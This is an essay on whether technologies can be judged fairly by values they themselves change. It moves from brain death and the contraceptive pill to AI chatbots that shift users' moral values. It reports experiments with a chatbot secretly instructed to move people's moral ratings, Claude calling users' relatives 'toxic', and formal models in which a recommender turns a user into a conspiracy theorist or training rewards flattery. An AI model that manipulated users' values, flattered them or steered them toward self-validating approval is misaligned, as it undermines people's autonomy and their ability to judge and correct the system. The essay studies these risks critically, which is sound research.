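Present norms are an unreliable guide, because every society has found its own norms reasonable, including societies that kept slaves. Future norms may be no better, since the technology being judged may have produced them. Agreement doesn't settle the matter either. Van de Poel describes the philosopher Graham Oddie's argument that if people care for one another and adjust their desires to take account of each other's, then under fairly mild conditions they all end up with the same desires. But if one of them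 is an egoist who never adjusts, the others may all end up with his desires.

Pragmatists answer that we don't need a final standard, because we can ask whether a new value solves the problem that prompted it. A solution can fail in practice, so this is not just a matter of opinion. A society that values growth above everything else may still end up with poisoned rivers. Van de Poel and Kudina expect each solution to create new problems, and think people can gradually improve their condition by continuing to investigate those problems. By this test, the concept of brain death was an improvement, because it let doctors make decisions about patients whose condition they had not known how to describe.

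A critic can ask who decided that the problem was solved. The Harvard criteria helped doctors, hospitals and people waiting for organs. Some critics have long objected that the Harvard committee was too concerned with the supply of organs and said little about what death is. They would say that it made a moral problem disappear by changing the meaning of "death". Van de Poel and Kudina themselves hold that people use their values to judge whether a situation has been resolved, and that those values may change during the inquiry. People could therefore judge a solution successful because their values had changed to fit it.

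The theory also relies on people noticing that something is wrong. Nickel and colleagues imagine a society that gets the pill and switches from praising chastity to praising reproductive autonomy within a year, without any argument. Pragmatists could not point to an inquiry to justify the new norm, because there would have been none. People may also feel that something is wrong but have no influence. If a new factory harms only poor families downstream, everyone else may consider the matter closed.

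Pragmatists can reply that an inquiry that leaves out those families is a bad inquiry. They can also say that moral realists still have to find out which values are correct, and have no better way to do it than looking at consequences and listening to objections. Both replies seem right. But if pragmatists insist on including the families regardless of what everyone else thinks, they are treating fairness as more than a tool that people may replace when it becomes inconvenient.

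Christine Korsgaard raises another worry, which van de Poel discusses, that people would probably stop believing in their values if they saw clearly that these were only subjective or only served a social function. A doctor who regards "dead" as a useful label for freeing a hospital bed may find it hard to tell a mother that her son has died. The doctor could answer that the label is useful because it marks a real and permanent loss. He would then be justifying the label by what happened to the patient, not just by its use to the hospital.

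### Judging the act and blaming the person

A later society with better values may still be wrong to blame people who lacked them. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) and questioned whether we should judge distant societies at all. He distinguished real confrontations between ways of life, where one group could adopt the other's outlook, from notional ones, where it could not. Our confrontation with the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai is notional, because nobody today can live that way. Williams thought words like "right" and "wrong" lose their point in such cases. He called this the relativism of distance, and allowed that judgements about justice might be an exception.

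Williams's view gives the people who introduced the ventilator little protection from judgment by today's values. Some people still hold the older definition of death, and a hospital could return to it tomorrow, so the confrontation between the old and new definitions is real. Most modern technologies are too recent to be distant in his sense.

Miranda Fricker rejects Bernard Williams's relativism but keeps something like it for blame. In her 2010 paper "The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance", she argues that we can judge that people in the past acted wrongly, but should not blame them if they went wrong only by following the moral thinking of their day. She thinks it is unfair to blame someone for failing to see what they were in no position to see.

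Fricker also describes disappointment as an attitude between blame and silence. In her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she discusses a father in *The Talented Mr Ripley*, set in the 1950s, who dismisses a young woman's correct suspicions as female intuition. Fricker does not blame him, because few men of his time would have done better. But we can be disappointed in him, because he could have listened to her, and some exceptional men might have.

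Later reviewers can use their own values to judge a past act, but not to decide whether to blame the person who did it. They can say that a factory owner in 1890 did wrong by pouring waste into a river, because the harm was real whatever anyone thought of it. To decide whether to blame him, they have to ask what he could have known and what moral ideas were available to him. If he had never heard anyone object to polluting a river, they might at most be disappointed in him. But if families downstream had brought their sick children to his office, he could have seen that the pollution was wrong without any new environmental values.

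The practitioner whose 1976 letter called for limiting pregnancy tests is harder to judge. The first kits were complicated, so there was some reason to worry that women would misread them. But women were already campaigning for more control over their own medical care, and anyone who worked in medicine could have heard their arguments. A later reviewer who thinks the letter was wrong doesn't have to excuse its writer on the ground that nobody knew better.

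## What if AI changes the values of those who will judge it?

The pill and the home pregnancy test changed what people could do, and their values changed as a result. An artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot can also discuss values with people directly. If these conversations change what people care about, a company that releases a chatbot influences the people who will later judge that decision.

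### What experiments have found

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a short conversation can have this effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for a lower rating if the participant had rated an act above 5, and for a higher rating if they had rated it below 5.

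Low ratings rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation, and high ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10. Two weeks later, when 47 of the participants rated the same scenarios again, the averages were 4.67 and 6.97, so the shifts had lasted. Ratings in the neutral condition stayed at about 5.4 throughout. The sample was small, and the rise in low ratings is based on only the 26 people who had given any.

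Since the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, its effect is hard to separate from regression to the mean. People who give an unusually extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nothing happens in between. The steady average in the neutral condition doesn't rule this out, because high and low ratings could both have moved towards the middle and cancelled each other out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. In a stronger design, the chatbot would also have pushed some high ratings higher and some low ones lower.

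They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that someone is trying to persuade her and still like him. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied chatbots that had no side to argue, following a plan they had registered in advance. Two hundred American adults wrote advice for people facing three real dilemmas and answered a questionnaire about their own values after each one. For the second dilemma, some participants spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The others read a fixed list of considerations written by the same models.

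Compared with the readers, people who had used a chatbot shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal interests and away from social ones. By the third dilemma, which everyone considered without a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared.

The different aims of the chatbots may explain why only one of the effects lasted, but the two studies also measured different things. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's general ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values active in a particular judgement. A conversation about a job offer may bring career success to mind, and the next problem may bring up other concerns. Teng and colleagues asked for verdicts on particular acts, then asked about the same acts again, so their participants may have remembered the chatbot's arguments or just their own last answers. Someone can become more lenient about one manager's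 favouritism without caring less about fairness in general.

If influence usually fades quickly, reviewers can reduce its effect by waiting a day before they judge, but a short wait won't help if the influence lasts for weeks, as Teng and colleagues found.

### Value judgements in everyday use

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret, because researchers rarely know what users valued beforehand. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot. For example, some users described a partner or relative, and Claude called that person "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the users cared about.

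Severe cases of each kind of distortion studied occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, although rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. These figures measure the potential for harm, because a woman who asks whether her brother is toxic may ignore the answer or may have already made up her mind. A few cases showed evidence of actual harm. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

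This research suggests that strong effects on values are uncommon in single conversations. It provides less evidence about small effects that build up over years of use, because studies of one conversation at a time cannot measure them.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

A designer who knew exactly how an AI system would change its users would still have to decide which of their values it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem into mathematical form. Engineers often train an AI system with a reward function, which scores each of its actions, so that it learns to achieve a high total. They usually assume that the user's preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead write the score as R_θ, where θ stands for the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's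 actions can change θ, and so change how the user scores its later actions.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. At first he scores each showing at −100, but one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each at +100. If the system stops showing the videos, he returns to his original state of mind. Assume doing nothing always scores 0.

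Suppose the system scores each action by the values Bob has at that moment. One showing gives a total of −100, two give 0, and three give 100 (−100 + 100 + 100). A system that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained on clicks have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

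Carroll and colleagues add that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose the system suggests physiotherapy exercises, which Bob hates until he tries them once and enjoys afterward. Most people would want it to keep suggesting them. The scores don't show how the change comes about or whether it is an improvement, and a designer needs to know both to tell the two cases apart.

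### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system. The last column of this table shows how each applies to Bob, assuming that he starts out disliking the videos and that the system plans at least three rounds ahead unless its objective is myopic.

| Objective | Values used to score each action | Main weakness | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
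| Real-time reward | The user's values at that moment | Rewards changing users so that they are easier to satisfy | Shows the videos |
| Final reward | The user's values at the end | Ignores what the user valued before the influence | Shows the videos |
| Initial reward | The user's values at the start | Entrenches those values | Does nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users improve on those values | Does nothing |
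| Constrained real-time reward | The user's values at that moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | May permit very little | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's values at that moment, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows some influence | Does nothing |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which values are correct | Depends on the values chosen |
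| ParetoUD | Every set of values the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction | Does nothing |

The myopic system leaves Bob alone because it counts only the first −100. But planning only one step ahead doesn't prevent every kind of harmful influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately and makes people trust the service less later, so a myopic system would choose it, while a system that planned further ahead might not.

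Privileged reward is a version of the idealised standard, and it has the same difficulty because someone must first decide which values are right. Initial reward, final reward and ParetoUD are meant to avoid that decision by using only values the user has or could have.

### Judging by the first values

Initial reward applies the present-values standard to a machine. The system maximises the sum of R_θ₀ over all its actions, where θ₀ is the user's state at the start. This protects Bob if the designer measures his preferences before he has seen any videos. If the designer measures them afterwards, the system keeps showing him the videos and draws him back if he loses interest. Measuring his preferences again next year may not help, because by then he will ask for more of them.

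A person who judges by her present values can reconsider them at her next decision, but a system trained once on a user's preferences keeps using them after his preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns from its first sessions that Charlie approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. It then encourages those habits, even if he would otherwise have begun to question them.

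Initial reward can also lead a system to change the user's values without protecting him from the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he discovers that he hates it. By his new values, each further round of encouragement scores −10. The system keeps encouraging him because it uses only the scores he gave before he started.

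### Judging by the last values

Final reward corresponds to the later-values standard. The system maximises the sum of R_θH over all its actions, where θ_H is the user's state at the end. This has some appeal because people often understand a decision better in hindsight, but here the system can create the hindsight that favours its actions. With Bob, this doesn't take three rounds. After one showing he is a conspiracy theorist and scores that showing at +100, higher than the 0 he would give to inaction.

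Carroll and colleagues say this objective gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Showing Bob the videos is a self-validating choice, and training a system on final reward will favor such choices. The researchers think reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, works roughly the same way. People read the chatbot's answers and say which they prefer, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more common. People may prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides information from them.

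### Requiring every set of values to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own method, ParetoUD, has two steps. First, the designer identifies which policies, or plans of action, are "unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies if its expected total score is at least as high as that of doing nothing, by every set of values the user could come to have. In symbols, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every set of values θ, where π is the policy and π_noop is inaction. Second, the designer chooses one of these policies that can't be improved by one set of values without becoming worse by another.

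This rule always permits at least one option, because inaction passes automatically, whereas the unanimity rule allowed Ana neither to stay nor to move. The system may show Bob cookery videos if he would score them at +5 under either set of values, but it may not show him the conspiracy videos, because they are worse than inaction by his original values.

But ParetoUD also rules out the physiotherapy exercises, for the same reason. Bob hates them under his original values, so the system cannot suggest them, however much he would come to enjoy them. Any single set of values the user might have can block a policy, even values we would want the user to avoid. Suppose a man's friends are drawing him into a cult, and an assistant could talk him out of it. The cult member he might become would prefer the assistant to do nothing, so ParetoUD forbids the assistant to intervene.

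*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests instead judging an AI system by standards for its role, which everyone with a stake would negotiate. We judge a librarian partly by whether he helps readers find what they are looking for, and would object if he tricked them into new interests, even if they ended up happy. Similar standards for AI could rule out manipulating Bob, and we wouldn't first have to settle which Bob is right. But people would have to revise these standards from time to time, and by then the AI systems being judged might have influenced the people negotiating them.

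### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how much. At each point in time, they measure the gap between the preferences a person is expected to have after using a system and those she would be expected to have under some baseline, such as not using it. They set one limit on the gap at any one time and another on the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

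Suppose Nadia's priorities are rated from 0 (all family) to 10 (all career), and she would stay at 4 without an assistant. The table shows what happens with two possible assistants over four months. The limits are 6 for the sum and 2 for any single month.

| Assistant | Nadia's priorities each month | Gaps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
| Gradual change | 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 |

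Only the second assistant is acceptable, although both leave Nadia at 6. Kanwal and Tran intend the monthly limit to control the speed of change, but their formula limits only the size of the change, and both assistants satisfy it. Here the limit on the sum rules out the sudden change. The formula also compares averages, so it would miss an assistant that was equally likely to move her up or down by 3 points.

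They add several other requirements. One is that a system should not make factual errors worse, which would help Bob if the videos contain false claims. Another is "reflective endorsement", which means that a person should still approve of what happened when she judges it by her final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist might well approve, so this requirement can't protect him on its own.

Limits of this kind are more flexible than ParetoUD, because they allow some influence even if one possible set of values opposes it. But they restrict good and bad influence alike, so an assistant that talked a man out of racism could break the same limit as one that talked him into it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. Someone must decide which preferences are harmful to make an exception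 for such cases, and that again requires a standard that doesn't come from the user.

### Following norms as they change

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, are more worried that AI will slow down changes that people need to make. In the mathematical model in their paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values from her past behaviour and draws her back towards them. Meanwhile, the values that work best in her society are slowly changing, and she learns about this from experience.

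In the simplest version of the model, with one user and steady social change, the user always lags behind by

(speed of social change ÷ her learning rate) × (1 + assistant's pull ÷ assistant's learning rate).

With the default settings, social change has a speed of 0.002, her learning rate is 0.05, and her lag without an assistant is 0.04. An assistant with a pull of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1 doubles the lag to 0.08. If the assistant learned about her four times as fast, the lag would fall to 0.05.

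The model also produces what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. The user trusts the assistant because it agrees with her, so she keeps using it even when both are badly out of date. If institutions follow public opinion, her lag slows them down too, which gives people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues connect this with Pettigrew's weighted average, pointing out that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a user's past selves and none to her future ones.

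Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's influence on the user, and making it learn faster, whenever her values are far from those that suit her society. But the assistant would have to know which values suit her society. In the model, these are the values that bring her the most utility, which might mean happiness or success in dealing with others. By that measure, an opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society would count as badly adapted. They say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, but an assistant that followed their proposal literally could not tell when it was.

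The model's main result also depends heavily on the assumption that assistants can only pull users towards their own past values, so it is not surprising that the assistants slow change down. The chatbots in the two experiments, however, moved people away from their earlier answers. Real assistants may do both, depending on their design and the subject.

### Finding a baseline

Several of these proposals compare a person with what she would have been like without the system. Researchers can estimate the difference by experiment as long as some people still don't use AI. Kanwal and Tran mention a similar study of social media, in which researchers randomly chose people to give up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

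Suppose, however, that nearly everyone in a town has used an AI assistant since childhood. Researchers could ask some of them to stop for a month, but their values would already reflect years of use, and their friends, teachers and newspapers would still be using AI. Residents who had always refused it would be a poor comparison, because they probably differed from their neighbours to begin with. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence depends on a policy of inaction, and they acknowledge that it is hard to say what inaction would mean in practice.

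Researchers could choose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching at all. A company could compare its new assistant with last year's. This is practical because the company can give the two versions to similar groups of users, but small changes can add up. If a rule allows each yearly version to move users up to 0.2 points from where the last one left them, ten versions could move them 2 points without breaking it. Also comparing each version with a fixed starting point would reveal the total change, although after ten years some of it would have other causes.

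Before a system spreads, a government could survey people's values and delay the system's release in some regions for a few years, then compare those regions with the rest. People in different regions influence one another, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be much better than trying to reconstruct a baseline after everyone had adopted the system.

### Approval from people the system has influenced

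People's approval of a system is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose people who have never used the system approve of it 80 per cent of the time if building it was right, and 30 per cent of the time if building it was wrong. If we start with even odds and calculate as we did for parents who are glad of their children, one such person's approval raises the chance that building it was right to about 73 per cent.

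Now suppose that using the system makes three-quarters of people approve of it whatever its merits, while the rest judge as before. The chance that a user approves is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95 if building it was right, and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.825 if it was wrong. Her approval raises the chance that it was right only to about 54 per cent. Her disapproval lowers that chance to about 22 per cent, just as it would without the influence. But fewer people will disapprove, and a company may be tempted to dismiss them as cranks.

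Asking more people doesn't solve this if nobody knows how strong the influence is. With the same figures, 90 per cent of users would approve of a good system that had persuaded half of them to approve regardless of its merits, and 90 per cent would also approve of a bad system that had persuaded six in seven. To tell the two systems apart, we would need to know what those users would have thought without the influence.

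Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude suggests that this is a practical problem. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to interactions with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. They may have liked hearing that they were right, or wanted someone else to decide for them. Either way, a company that relied on these ratings could make its chatbot worse, as judged by the values those users would have on reflection.

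Market demand has a similar weakness. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Strong sales are then weaker evidence that it has made people's lives better.

### Value lock-in

If people approve of a system because it has influenced them, they are likely to keep using it, and it will keep influencing them. In the worst case, this leads to value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that people are unlikely to correct it later.

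*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen. Suppose Rosa suspects that crime in her town is rising and says so to a chatbot that learns from its users. When she later asks the chatbot about crime, its answer partly reflects what she and other users told it. She takes the answer for independent evidence, so she counts her own opinion twice and becomes more confident. The chatbot then learns from her greater confidence.

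In their mathematical model, users try to estimate some quantity, such as the crime rate, from their own observations and from the chatbot's answers. If N − 1 users each give the chatbot's view a weight of b, and the chatbot gives each user's view a weight of a, everyone becomes fixed on a false estimate whenever

(N − 1) × a × b > 1.

With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. If both are 0.05, it takes more than 400 users. A popular chatbot may still be below the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to opinions from larger groups, and that fact-checking and the chatbot's own sources of knowledge may counteract the feedback.

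They also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 users and the authority they consulted. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had damaged her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. The simulated users started in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all held much the same view. But language models may defer to an authority more easily than people do.

Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in people's messages to GPT models after new versions came out. They also found some increases, perhaps because users had discovered more uses for the models. Messages are an indirect guide to values. People might write to a chatbot about fewer topics because they have learned what it is good at.

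The mathematical result doesn't carry over directly to moral questions, because it concerns a quantity with a correct value. When people come to agree about a moral question, we can't measure how far they are from the truth. But the double counting would still matter. If millions of people condemned or approved of something after consulting the same chatbot, their agreement would look like millions of separate judgements when it was partly one judgement repeated.

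### What could restore an independent review

A society could ask reviewers who have not used the system, such as people in a region where its release was delayed. Their approval would be better evidence than users' approval, but they might know less about what the system does. They could learn more by studying its effects on users and asking users about their reasons, as Harman's Cecile does with parents.

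Reviewers who use a rival company's chatbot may not be independent enough. Rahman and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in much the same direction. A panel with one user of each could agree because the chatbots had influenced all three people in the same way.

Records of earlier values would also help. Teng and colleagues could detect a change only because their participants had rated the scenarios before talking to the chatbot. A council that wants to use AI in its schools could write down now what it hopes to achieve, which losses it would not accept and what evidence would change its mind. Like the professor's list of reasons to come home, such a record can show that values have changed but not whether they have become worse. Suppose the council writes that it will stop using AI if pupils can no longer defend an opinion without help. If that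 happens and the council of 2036 isn't worried, its members can ask why.

Reversible steps let reviewers act on what they find. Kanwal and Tran recommend that a system keep a person's options open when it is uncertain what she really wants. A council could similarly introduce AI in a few schools first and keep enough teachers and textbooks to go back. But a trial can change the people who will decide whether to end it, just as a year abroad changes the professor. The council could therefore set the review date in advance and choose some of the reviewers from outside the schools that use the system.

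These measures work best together. A record shows that values have changed, and outside reviewers can question the change, but neither helps much if the council has already dismissed its teachers.

### Freezing today's values

All these measures give earlier values some protection, and critics can object that this is lock-in too. Suppose engineers in 1950 had built assistants to preserve the values of their time. The assistants might have advised wives to obey their husbands and gay men to seek a cure. Anyone who later reviewed them by the values of 1950 would have concluded that they were working well. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this kind of entrenchment, and Bob's case shows how it happens to one person if the designer measures his preferences at the wrong time.

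The objection is strong against giving earlier values a veto, but weaker against keeping a record of them, because later reviewers can read the record and reject it. Limiting an AI system's influence also leaves people free to change one another's minds, as they did about marriage and homosexuality after 1950. But if most people come to rely on AI for news and advice, it becomes harder to separate AI's influence from people's influence on one another. An assistant that avoided influencing its user's values might never mention the argument that would have changed her mind.

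Tomašev and colleagues extended their model to include assistants that follow a fixed set of principles written by their developers. In the model, these principles drew different communities towards the same values, even when the communities had little contact. Developers who use such principles to prevent manipulation could therefore reduce the variety of values that people need in order to notice mistakes.

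Waiting also has drawbacks, mainly for people who are treated badly under current values. Suppose a government delays a system for five years to measure its effects, and the system would have made people less cruel to prisoners. Prisoners then endure five more years of cruelty that the system would have reduced. If the system would instead have made people crueller and unable to see anything wrong with it, the delay could protect prisoners for much longer than five years. The government doesn't know in advance which would happen, and the prisoners have more at stake than most of the people it will survey.
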